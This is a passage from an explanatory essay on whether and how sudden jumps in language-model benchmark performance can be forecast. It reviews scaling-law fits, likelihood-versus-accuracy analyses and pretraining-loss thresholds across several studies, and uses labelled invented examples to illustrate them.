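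Forecasters can fit the law to a benchmark in two ways. In a dataset-level fit, they average the pass rates over all the questions and fit one line to the averages. In an instance-level fit, they fit a line to each question and average the predictions. The dataset-level fit is simpler, but the easier question in the table dominates the average, and its pass rate is already approaching its maximum while the harder question's has barely begun to rise.

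*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that, as a model makes more attempts at each question, a benchmark's average improves as a power law only when enough of the questions have pass rates close to zero. This is much slower than the improvement on any one question, where the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. How the average improves therefore depends heavily on the questions whose pass rates are hardest to measure.

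Instance-level fits are difficult for the hardest questions, because measured pass rates that are all zero show no trend to extrapolate. Hu and colleagues instead use the loss on the reference answer, which can be measured even if the model never passes. They estimate how loss relates to pass rate on easier questions, where the pass rate is above zero. For each hard question, they extrapolate the loss to the larger model and use that relationship to convert it into a pass rate.

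The conversion from loss to pass rate differs between tasks, so each new task needs some measured passes. Even within a task, two questions with the same loss can have different pass rates. Hu and colleagues accept that loss alone can't predict performance, and say they would not need loss if they could sample until the model had passed every question. The method also assumes that the relation found on easy questions holds on hard ones. With no passes on the hard questions, nobody can check this until the larger model exists.

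### Predicting the 2.4-billion-parameter model

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, with 20 training tokens per parameter. They trained the first series on code and the second on a mixture of code and general text. In each series, they used the six smaller models to predict the largest model's performance. The final training losses followed a scaling law closely, despite temporary spikes in the two largest models.

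The table gives all eight predictions, with errors relative to the measured value:

| Task and series | Measured pass rate | Dataset-level prediction | Error | Instance-level prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 5.990% | 6.550% | +9.3% | 5.987% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.279% | 5.191% | +21.3% | 4.402% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.346% | 0.377% | +9.0% | 0.352% | +1.7% |
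| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.2608% | 0.2381% | −8.7% | 0.3112% | +19.3% |

The paper's abstract gives only the 0.05% error, the smallest of the eight. That result must be partly luck, because random sampling alone would change the measured pass rate by more than that if the researchers repeated the test. A prediction with an error of 10% or 20% would still be useful to a developer, and most of the predictions were at least that accurate. The instance-level fit was better on three of the four tests but clearly worse on Emoji Movie.

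The straight lines on the double-logarithm plots make the predictions look more accurate than the errors in the table do. The dataset-level prediction for HumanEval in the second series missed the measured score by 21%, but the gap on the plot is only 0.06 units. Taking the logarithm twice turns large relative differences in a small pass rate into small distances on the plot.

The extrapolation was also short. The target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and used about 2.5 times as much compute, while the models in the fit spanned a factor of about 1,800 in compute.

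The target model didn't solve any of these tasks either. At a pass rate of 0.26%, a conventional run of Emoji Movie, with one sampled answer to each of the 41 remaining questions, would still score zero about nine times out of ten. The experiment is good evidence that researchers can detect progress while the benchmark score is still zero, and that this progress can follow a scaling law over a short range, but it doesn't show that they can forecast the jump.

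### Accelerated emergence

Some tasks didn't follow the straight line. Hu and colleagues looked at eight BIG-Bench tasks called unnatural in-context learning, in which the model has to work out an odd rule, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, from a few examples in the prompt. On five of the eight tasks, the plot of log(−log(pass rate)) against log N curved downwards, so the pass rate was growing faster than the law predicts, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence.

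An invented example shows how much the curvature matters. Three tasks have identical pass rates on the two smallest models and then diverge:

| Relative model size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than the law | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| On the law | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.60% |
| Accelerated emergence | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.37% | 3.5% |

A forecaster who applied the law to the two smallest models would predict the middle row correctly but underestimate the bottom row by a factor of nearly six. "Accelerated emergence" refers only to growth that is faster than the law predicts. The term is narrower than "emergent ability", since a task that follows the law exactly can still seem to jump on an ordinary plot.

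The evidence is fairly limited. Each task had only 20 questions, and each curve had points for at most seven models. Three tasks lacked one or two of these points because the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts. The researchers also report that on a two-digit arithmetic task, larger models did worse over part of the size range.

One popular explanation for emergence is that a task needs several reasoning steps and the model has to get all of them right. Hu and colleagues prove that this bends the curve the other way. Suppose each step's success rate follows the task scaling law with its own c_i and α_i, and the overall pass rate is the product of the steps. Then:

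log(−log(pass rate)) = log(Σ c_i × N^(−α_i))

The second derivative of this expression with respect to log N is a weighted variance of the α_i, where each step's weight is its share of the total −log(pass rate). A variance can't be negative, so the curve is straight if every step improves at the same rate and otherwise bends upwards, which means that growth slows down. It slows because the model soon masters the steps that improve quickly, and further gains then depend mostly on the slowest step.

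The theorem does not undermine the argument about all-or-nothing scoring. If each step follows the law and the steps' success probabilities multiply, their product can still rise steeply, but no faster than the law predicts.

As an alternative, Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several circuits, meaning parts of the network that each solve the task in their own way. They borrow the idea from research on grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Suppose each circuit follows the scaling law and the model's pass rate is that of its best circuit. Then:

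log(−log(pass rate)) = the smallest of (log c_i − α_i × log N)

Each circuit contributes a straight line, and the curve follows the lowest of these lines, so it either stays straight or bends downwards. A downward bend, called accelerated emergence, occurs where a circuit that started out worse but improves faster becomes the best one.

Suppose one circuit has −log(pass rate) equal to 8 × N^(−0.1) and another has 12 × N^(−0.5), with N measured in multiples of the smallest model's size. The first circuit improves more slowly but starts with a higher pass rate, 0.03% against 0.0006%. The second overtakes it at about N = 2.8. At N = 64, the first circuit has a pass rate of 0.5% and the second has 22%. A forecaster who had tested only models below the crossover would have predicted 0.5% for a model of that size.

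Under this strict version of the hypothesis, more sampling wouldn't have helped, because the weaker circuit has no effect on the output until it takes over. If real models blend their circuits, its effect might be detectable earlier.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea by fitting a blend of two circuits to their curves, and it matched the data better than a straight line did. A better fit was to be expected, since the blend has four adjustable numbers and the line has two. They call their validation "superficial" and say it remains unknown whether the mechanism is real. They also say that they only fitted the accelerating curves and are far from predicting them. Their ethics statement warns that a stronger, unknown circuit might take over from the one that governs the early results.

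### Later tests with larger models

Hu and colleagues didn't test the law on models of 10 billion parameters or more, but others have since. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues ran the closest match to that experiment in 2025, also measuring very small pass rates. They tested the Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from GSM8K (school maths) and 128 from MATH (competition maths). They then held out the score of the model trained with the most compute, and predicted it from models trained with less compute and earlier checkpoints, using a similar law based on compute.

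On GSM8K, the predictions became reliable once the fit included a model within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. When all the models in the fit used less compute than that, the fitted constants were unstable. A factor of 100 is a big improvement on a factor of 2.5, but "reliable" means an error of about 10% in −log(pass rate). At a true pass rate of 1%, the predicted pass rate would be off by a factor of about 1.6.

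The same results cast doubt on one simplification behind the law, Hu and colleagues' assumption that an infinitely large model would have no loss. For single attempts at GSM8K, the best fit to the Pythia models had a remainder of about 2 in −log(pass rate), which would cap the pass rate at around 14% regardless of training compute. The remainder vanished when each model had about 100 attempts per question. Leaving it out of a forecast may overstate progress, but including it adds another number to estimate from the same few points.

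Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the law to ordinary benchmark scores (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025). For multiple-choice tests, they subtracted the score expected from guessing and rescaled the remainder. They then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. The average error was 2 percentage points over 12 benchmarks and 5.6 on GSM8K.

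This is encouraging evidence that the law describes scores that are already rising. It is weak evidence about early warning, because Krajewski and colleagues left out any model that scored within 5 percentage points of chance. They also found that extrapolation was reliable only above a compute threshold that varied by task. When they trained on web text with little code or maths, scores on code and maths tasks stayed at chance.

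In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss. They found a close fit to a linear law, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases, and small changes in the experiment could alter the trend completely. They tested a different relation from Hu and colleagues' law, but their result is a reason not to assume that a good fit on one task will carry over to the next.

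The largest target so far is a 70-billion-parameter model trained at ByteDance by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) and described in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*. The largest model they used for fitting had 12 billion parameters, so the target had about 5.7 times the parameters and used 27 times the compute. They compared several forecasting methods on eight benchmarks. One of these, an extrapolation of pass rates modelled on Hu and colleagues' work, missed by 5.0 percentage points on average and by 8.8 on MATH. They took only 100 samples per question and so could hardly measure pass rates below 1%, which means this wasn't a full test of PassUntil.

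Their own method groups questions whose pass rates grow in similar ways, fits a curve to each group, and drops the groups that show no usable trend. It then converts the predicted score on the remaining questions into a score for the whole benchmark. The average error fell to 1.55 points, but part of that gain came from calibrating the last step with the results of Qwen2-72B, an existing open model of about the same size as the target. Without those results, the error was 2.65 points. A developer training the first model of its size would have no similar model to calibrate with.

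Xu and colleagues think PassUntil requires too much computation for routine use, but say that it tends to work better than their method for target models of around 10 billion parameters, where the small models have only just begun to solve many of the questions. Before grouping the questions, they removed those that none of their small models solved in 100 attempts. They write that they can't estimate when the ability to solve these questions will emerge.

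## Why can the right answer's likelihood rise while accuracy stays flat?

Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option is most likely, so it stays flat if the wrong options become more likely at the same rate as the correct one. Forecasters who want an early signal will probably turn to likelihood, because lucky guesses make repeated sampling a poor tool on these tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the steps from likelihood to accuracy to find where that signal weakens.

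### From log-likelihood to accuracy

The calculation applies to one model and one question at a time. Let p(k) be the probability that the model continues the question with option k, out of everything it could write. The evaluator then computes:

1. The log-likelihood of the correct option, log p(correct).
2. Its probability over the vocabulary, p(correct), which undoes the logarithm.
3. Its option share, s(correct) = p(correct) / Σ p(k), where the sum covers all the options offered.
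4. The Brier score, Σ (y(k) − s(k))², where y(k) is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.
5. Accuracy, which is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

The first two steps involve only the correct option, and the third adds the wrong ones. The Brier score and accuracy are both calculated from the shares.

Suppose the correct option on a four-option question has a probability of 0.4. The model gets the question right if the three wrong options have 0.2 each, but gets it wrong if one of them has 0.6 and the other two have 0. The correct option's log-likelihood (−0.92) and option share (0.4) are the same in both cases, but the Brier score is 0.48 in the first and 0.72 in the second. With four options, the model is always right when the correct option's share is above 0.5 and always wrong when it is below 0.25. Between those values, the result depends on how the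 wrong options split the rest.

Likelihood can also rise because a model has learned the format of the answer, such as the fact that a letter or a short noun phrase should come next. The table shows an invented question before and after a model learns the format, and then after it learns something about the answer:

| | Before | Format learned | Answer learned too |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(correct option) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
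| p(strongest wrong option) | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| p(each of the other two) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total on the four options | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-likelihood of correct option | −3.91 | −1.61 | −1.20 |
| Option share of correct option | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Brier score | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Learning the format makes every option ten times likelier and leaves the last three rows unchanged. The later change only raises the correct option's probability by half, but it takes the model from wrong to right. Rearranging the definition of option share separates the two effects:

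log p(correct) = log(total probability on the options) + log(option share)

A rise in log-likelihood can come from either term, but only the second concerns the choice between options. The options' total probability can't exceed one, so the gains from learning the answer format eventually run out. This may happen early if the options are single letters. If the scorer compares full answer texts, the total can stay tiny for much longer because the model could write something else, which leaves more room for false alarms.

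Whether such a rise is a false alarm also depends on the scoring. If the evaluator samples a written answer from the model, the pass rate on this question is p(correct), which rises from 2% to 20% when the model learns the format. Format is part of the task in that case, but it is irrelevant when the scorer compares only the listed options.

### Format learning in real models

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) measured separately how changes to the prompt affect accuracy and the total probability on the answer options. It tested six models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, including 1,140 questions from MMLU. When the prompt contained neither the question nor the options, the MMLU options got about 0% of the probability on average. Listing the options without the question raised this to 67%, while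 accuracy rose only from about 24% to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question then raised the total probability on the options by only about 3 percentage points, but accuracy by about 12.

For some models, prompts that put more probability on the answer options tended to give lower accuracy. On MMLU, the rank correlation between that probability and accuracy, across prompt formats and numbers of worked examples, was −0.84 for both OPT-30B and a mid-sized GPT-3 model. It was close to 1 for two instruction-tuned models. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that OPT-30B and the GPT-3 model did best with the bare question because it looks most like ordinary text.

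These experiments changed the prompt but not the model, so they can't show what happens as models grow. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. The correct and the wrong options both became more likely as model size increased. Xia and colleagues had expected the wrong options to become less likely, since most are factually wrong. Sequences of completely random tokens also became more likely, possibly because larger models are better at matching whatever text came before, even if it is noise.

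Xia and colleagues then selected six tasks on which accuracy had jumped and plotted the results against perplexity on general text (the exponential of the pretraining loss). Accuracy climbed steeply once perplexity fell below 8, and in the 30-billion and 175-billion-parameter models the gap between correct and wrong options started to widen at the same point. Wei and colleagues had found much the same pattern on their classification tasks with LaMDA. Before the gap widened, the correct answers had been getting likelier, but so had the wrong ones, so a forecaster watching only the correct answers could not have predicted when the models would start to favour them.

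Twelve other tasks show a different problem with averages. Accuracy rose steadily on these tasks, but the average perplexities of the correct and wrong options fell together for most of the range and separated only near the end. Presumably the correct option became more likely than the wrong ones on some questions while the averages barely moved apart.

### How each step weakens the link with compute

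Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured the loss of signal question by question, using five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, with MMLU split by subject. They estimated each model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and compute across the models or checkpoints within each family. A correlation of 1 means the score rose in step with compute, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

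On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct option. Using the likelihood itself didn't change rank correlations, because it ranks the models in the same order. The proportion of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40% when the score was the correct option's share of the total probability given to the listed options, and it fell further when the score was accuracy.

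The other benchmarks followed the same pattern. Log-likelihood correlated best with compute, followed by probability over the vocabulary, option share, Brier score and accuracy. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues checked this ordering across benchmarks, model families and four ways of summarising the correlations. It held at least 82.4% of the time with Pearson's correlation, 85.6% with Spearman's and 90.4% with Kendall's.

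Replacing option share with the Brier score barely changed the correlations and didn't restore the ones lost at the previous step. This complicates the 2023 argument, in which using the Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear. The Brier score changes smoothly as the option shares change, but the shares may not change smoothly with compute. On MathQA and the conceptual physics part of MMLU, almost any probability for the correct option could occur with almost any option share.

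Part of the high correlation under log-likelihood reflects general progress in language, which option share is supposed to remove, so the drop from 90% to 40% isn't purely a loss of useful information. Some of the families are checkpoints of a single run, and those of the largest Pythia model range from 2 million training tokens to 300 billion. A model has learned hardly any English after 2 million tokens, so over that range nearly any sensible answer becomes likelier, whether right or wrong.

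Another reason accuracy correlates weakly with compute is that a single question scores only 0 or 1. If the largest of eight models gets a question right and the other seven get it wrong, the rank correlation is just 0.58, even though no model does worse than a smaller one. Option share doesn't have this limitation because it can take any value between 0 and 1, so the wrong options are still the best explanation for the biggest drop in correlation.

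Averages over a whole benchmark look much more regular. Krajewski and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves relating benchmark accuracy to log-probability, loss and the Brier score, and most of the fits had an R² above 0.95. They concluded that it hardly matters which of these measures a forecaster uses. But their models shared one training recipe, and a curve can fit that well overall and still predict poorly where the flat part ends.

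### Why wrong options don't average out

Probability that leaves one wrong option often goes to another, but Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a large benchmark, because accuracy isn't a linear function of the probabilities.

If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.28 and each of three wrong options 0.24, it answers the question correctly. If 0.06 then moves from any wrong option to another, the second rises to 0.30 and the model answers incorrectly, even though the correct option still has 0.28 and the wrong options still average 0.24.

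On other questions, the effect is reversed. If the correct option has a probability of 0.28 and the wrong ones have 0.34, 0.19 and 0.19, moving 0.07 from the strongest wrong option to either of the weaker ones changes the model's answer from wrong to right. The net effect on a benchmark's accuracy depends on how many questions of each type it contains, and that mix changes as models improve.

Average accuracy can still follow a smooth curve. If the fluctuations have a similar spread from one model size to the next, their combined effect across thousands of questions may be fairly steady. That would help to explain why Krajewski and colleagues could forecast benchmark averages from compute without modelling the wrong options. But they forecast only scores that were already above chance. While accuracy is flat, a forecaster needs to know how close the correct option is to overtaking the most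 likely wrong one on each question, and the average probability of the wrong options doesn't show this.

### Forecasting each option separately

The obvious remedy is to fit a trend to every option on every question and work out where the lines cross. On MMLU that would mean more than 60,000 curves. Suppose, for simplicity, that the log-probabilities of the correct option and its strongest rival both rise in a straight line with the log of compute, C:

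log p(correct) = a + b × log C

log p(rival) = a′ + b′ × log C

The correct option becomes more likely than the wrong one once log C passes (a′ − a) / (b − b′), provided that b is larger than b′. This point is hard to predict when both options are improving at similar rates, because the denominator is then small.

Suppose the correct option trails the leading wrong option by 0.4 in log-probability. If the correct option gains 1.0 for every tenfold increase in compute and the wrong one gains 0.8, the correct option will take the lead after a 100-fold increase. If the wrong option gains 0.9 instead, that will take a 10,000-fold increase, and if it gains 0.7, only about a 22-fold increase. With an error of 0.1 in one of these rates, a jump in accuracy predicted for the next model or two may instead be many years away.

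In the 2024 data, the probabilities of correct and wrong options tended to rise together, but for a given probability of the correct option, the probability on wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues took the joint rise as a hint that wrong options might have scaling laws of their own, and left fitting those laws to future work. Their analysis used scores from entire model families, and they didn't test any forecasts by hiding the larger models' results.

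Two later studies each provide part of what such a forecast would need. Both use item response theory, a method from human testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's properties from the same set of answers.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, a paper that Schaeffer and Koyejo also worked on, connect the method to compute. They found that a model's estimated ability, θ, rises roughly in a straight line with the log of training compute. Each question has a difficulty, z, and a discrimination, d, which sets how sharply the score responds to ability:

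predicted probability of the correct option = 1 / (1 + exp(−d × (θ − z)))

Truong and colleagues fitted this to 6,612 checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters, on 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They then tested whether it could predict which of two training datasets would produce the more accurate 1-billion-parameter model. The method matched or beat ordinary scaling laws on seven benchmarks, but it produced no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where they say the questions are too alike in difficulty.

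The formula's main limitation for early warning is that it has only one curve per question, for the correct option. The paper leaves modeling each answer category separately to future work. The method also needs difficulty estimates based on the results of models already tested, and it isn't clear how well anyone could estimate difficulty for questions still far beyond every existing model.

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, do model the wrong options. They gave each option its own response curve, using 189 models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks:

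share of option k = exp(a(k) × θ + c(k)) / Σ exp(a(j) × θ + c(j))

Here c(k) is the option's general appeal, a(k) is how that appeal changes with ability, and the sum is over all the options. The full version adds corrections for overconfidence, bias toward certain answer positions such as "A", and guessing when a question is too hard.

The wrong options that models chose carried information about their ability. For example, on a science question whose answer is "the Sun", models with partial knowledge tend to choose "Saturn". When the researchers estimated each model's ability from only the questions it got wrong, the ranking of models had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking based on all their answers. On held-out answers, the method predicted which option a model would choose 70.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the best method that recorded only whether answers were right or wrong.

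This is good evidence that preferences among wrong options follow patterns that can be modelled. But Fei and colleagues held out random pairs of models and questions, so the fit could draw on other models' answers to the same question, including those of stronger models. A forecaster predicting the next model has no stronger models to learn from. Fei and colleagues also fitted their curves against ability, and they don't estimate how much compute a model needs to reach a given ability. Nobody appears to have fitted curves for each option to small models alone and then correctly predicted when a larger model would start getting the questions right.

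### Early signals and late ones

Raw likelihood can still be useful for other decisions, such as choosing a training dataset. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained the models that Truong and colleagues used, which cover 25 training datasets and 14 model sizes. They tested which measurement on small models best predicts which dataset will give the highest accuracy at 1 billion parameters. On five of ten benchmarks, raw likelihood at the smaller scales predicted this better than either accuracy or measures that penalise probability on wrong options.

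Even the total probability of all the options worked well on those five, although it contains no information about which option is correct. One possible reason is that datasets with more text resembling the questions make every option likelier and also help the models learn the subject. But Magnusson and colleagues were ranking datasets at a fixed target size. A measure can put two datasets in the right order without showing whether a model trained on either one will beat chance, or how much compute that would take.

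A forecaster trying to predict when accuracy will jump can at least check for format learning by comparing the rise in log p(correct) with the rise in the log of the total probability on the options. If both have risen by 2.3, as in the invented example, the model has not got better at choosing among the options. This check needs no extra model runs if the evaluator has already scored every option.

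After this check, only option share remains, and it may move too late to give much warning. On the six OPT tasks with jumps, the average gap between correct and wrong options appeared at about the same perplexity as the jump in accuracy, so a forecaster who waited for the gap would have had a lead time close to 1. Individual questions might provide earlier warning, because the correct option's probability can approach that of the most likely wrong option for some time before exceeding it. The difference between the two options' log-probabilities on each question would show this, but an average over all the options can easily hide it.

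## Do some jumps survive continuous scoring?

Some jumps remain sudden when researchers score probabilities, so all-or-nothing scoring does not produce every jump. On two large exam benchmarks, the probability of the correct option stayed at the level of guessing until pretraining loss fell to a certain value, then began to rise. In experiments with small models, runs that differed only in random seed fell into two groups, one with the skill and one without, and the groups differed in loss as well as accuracy. Both results apply to a narrower range of tasks than the debate about emergence usually covers.

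### A threshold in pretraining loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute. Size alone is a poor guide to how much a model has learned, since a small model trained on a lot of text can have a lower loss than a large one trained on little.

They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. All the models used the same training text and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tests were six English datasets and six Chinese counterparts.

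Du and colleagues found that checkpoints with the same loss had about the same score, whichever model they came from. When they plotted the scores against compute, the three models' curves separated on most tasks. On eight datasets (covering trivia, reading comprehension, everyday inference and the meaning of pronouns), scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, the school maths problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

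Surprisingly, these very different tests share a threshold. Du and colleagues think the common factor is difficulty. Question format is an unlikely explanation, because RACE, a reading-comprehension exam with prompts much like MMLU's, was among the eight datasets that improved from the start.

Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens each. The final models fell on the same curves as the checkpoints. But none of them scored clearly above chance on the four difficult datasets, so a forecaster with only these models would have seen no clear gains there. The evidence for the threshold therefore comes from three training runs.

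Other model families show a similar pattern. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On MMLU and GSM8K, all three sizes began to beat chance at about the same pretraining loss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports the same for small models trained on an artificial recall task. The larger models acquired the skill after fewer training examples, but nearly all sizes acquired it at about the same loss.

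Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher pretraining loss and present at lower pretraining loss. If performance is rescaled so that guessing scores 0, then:

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as L falls. For a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of parameters, N, as L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model. Setting this equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

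N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This is attractive for forecasting, because scaling laws predict pretraining loss well. But nobody knows η until some model has crossed it. Before then, a forecaster knows only that it lies below the lowest loss reached so far. The required model size is also sensitive to η. With invented values of 1.7 for L∞ and 0.3 for α, lowering η from 2.2 to 2.1 roughly doubles that size.

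### Hedged guesses and the 0.75 baseline

Accuracy might stay flat only because it depends on the top-ranked option alone, so Du and colleagues rescored the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The correct option's probability stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold, then rose. The Brier score, however, was already improving before the threshold, which at first looks like the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2023.

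But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. In both benchmarks, the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. The table shows three invented models that ignore the question and one that has learned a little:

| Option shares | Average share of correct option | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on "A", 0 on the rest | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 on "A", 0.1 on each of the rest | 0.25 | 1.02 |
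| 0.25 on every option | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.34 on the correct option, 0.22 on each of the rest | 0.34 | 0.58 |

If a model gives the four options equal probability, the squared errors are 0.75² for the correct option and 0.25² for each of the other three, which add up to 0.75. No model that ignores the question can do better on average. A fall from 1.50 to 0.75 can therefore happen just because the model has stopped favouring one letter. Du and colleagues' models did no better than 0.75 until they reached the loss threshold.

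A score above 0.75 does not prove that a model has learned nothing, though. A model that picked one option with complete certainty and was right 40% of the time would score 1.2, although it had clearly learned something. Its average probability for the correct option would be 0.40, which would reveal that learning. The average probability is therefore better evidence that the models had learned little before the threshold.

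The baseline also matters for the LaMDA tasks on which the Brier score had made jumps disappear. Du and colleagues examined four of these and suspected that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options, because the smallest model's score on one task was otherwise implausibly good. If so, uniform guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five, and only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing. The smooth curves would then mostly show small models' guesses becoming closer to uniform. The objection is good, but it depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues calculated their scores.

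In a separate check, Snell and colleagues found that the jump remained under a continuous log-probability score on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

In Du and colleagues' experiment, the curves climb gradually once the loss is below the threshold. Under continuous scoring, then, the curves still bend where progress starts, but they have no vertical step. The exact position of the bend is hard to measure in noisy data. Near chance, accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU's 14,042 questions and about 1.2 points on the 1,346 C-Eval questions they used, so slow progress could have begun somewhat earlier.

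### What could improve during the flat stretch

Du and colleagues used continuous scoring only on the multiple-choice benchmarks. They scored the two maths datasets by exact match after the model had written out its reasoning, and that kind of score can stay near zero while the model steadily improves.

The GSM8K threshold may be a product of the scoring, even if the MMLU threshold is not. Du and colleagues note that even the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on GSM8K. But Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues sampled repeatedly from the same family of models and found small pass rates that rose regularly enough with compute to extrapolate.

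Two checkpoints with the same score on maths problems can also differ in how much they gain from further training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model, saved after 462 billion and 839 billion training tokens. Both scored 3.5% on a set of maths problems under greedy decoding. After the same further training, the earlier checkpoint's best score was 8.5% and the later one's was 55.0%. The comparison matched only the greedy scores, so the two checkpoints may already have differed in the probabilities they gave to correct solutions.

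The same doubt applies to MMLU, because in Du and colleagues' test the model chooses an option without writing out any working. A model might get steadily better at each step of a chemistry problem long before it can pick the right letter immediately. A flat choice score therefore does not show that the likelihood of a worked solution was flat.

Nor was the raw likelihood of the correct option necessarily flat. Wei and colleagues had already seen it rise on classification tasks where LaMDA scored at chance. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied this relationship in more than 6,000 checkpoints. They found that the loss on correct answers generally follows a smooth curve:

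task loss ≈ K × (pretraining loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the models could reach on general text and on the task, and K and κ are fitted constants. The formula worked equally well on ARC Challenge for Mamba, a model that never beat chance there. The loss on correct answers can therefore fall steadily while the option share stays flat.

### Why 2.2 is not a universal number

The value of 2.2 applies only to models with Du and colleagues' training text and tokenizer. Loss per token depends on token length. If tokens average four bytes, a loss of 2.2 equals 0.79 bits per byte. A model that predicted the same text equally well with three-byte tokens would have a loss of 1.65 per token.

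Du and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest testing different models on one public set of text with a measure that adjusts for vocabulary. That should correct for differences in tokenizer, but probably not for differences in training text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models on the same text in bits per byte, and found that changing the training data still substantially shifted the relation between general loss and task loss. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture usually made little difference. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports a similar result for two series of models with the same architecture but very different training data, in which models with the same validation loss could have different task scores.

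A developer who changes the mixture of training data therefore can't assume that an old threshold still applies. The threshold also isn't a hard limit on what a model can learn. Snell and colleagues found that finetuning on a task (training the model further on examples of it) let weaker checkpoints score above chance, and that more examples moved the threshold further.

### Smooth trajectories in the OPT models

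Xia and colleagues concluded the opposite. When they tested checkpoints from the training of the OPT models, accuracy on their six tasks with jumps fluctuated a lot but grew smoothly overall as perplexity fell. They took this as support for the view that jumps disappear under finer measurement, whether through a continuous score or more checkpoints.

Du and colleagues reply that the perplexity of the correct option, which Xia and colleagues used, is the wrong measure because the perplexity of the wrong options can improve just as much. They add that in Xia and colleagues' own data, the perplexities of the correct and wrong options separate only late in training, which they count as evidence for emergence.

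The reply is right about perplexity, but it doesn't explain the smooth accuracy curves. Accuracy already depends on the wrong options, and Xia and colleagues found that it rose gradually on the tasks where it had seemed to jump.

The two findings may be more compatible than either side suggests. The three largest OPT models that Xia and colleagues tested have 13, 30 and 175 billion parameters, so a plot of finished models has large gaps. Adding checkpoints fills these gaps, and an apparent step between two models can turn out to be a slope. Du and colleagues also found a slope, but after a flat stretch. Accuracy on the six OPT tasks climbed steeply once perplexity fell below 8, which is equivalent to a loss of about 2.1. This is close to Du and colleagues' 2.2, but the training texts and tokenizers differed, so it is weak evidence of a common threshold.

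The remaining disagreement is over whether the flat stretch is really flat. The OPT results can't settle this, because Xia and colleagues used only tasks with fewer than 1,000 questions and the scores varied widely between checkpoints. Du and colleagues used much larger tests, but only for a few benchmarks.

### The same model trained hundreds of times

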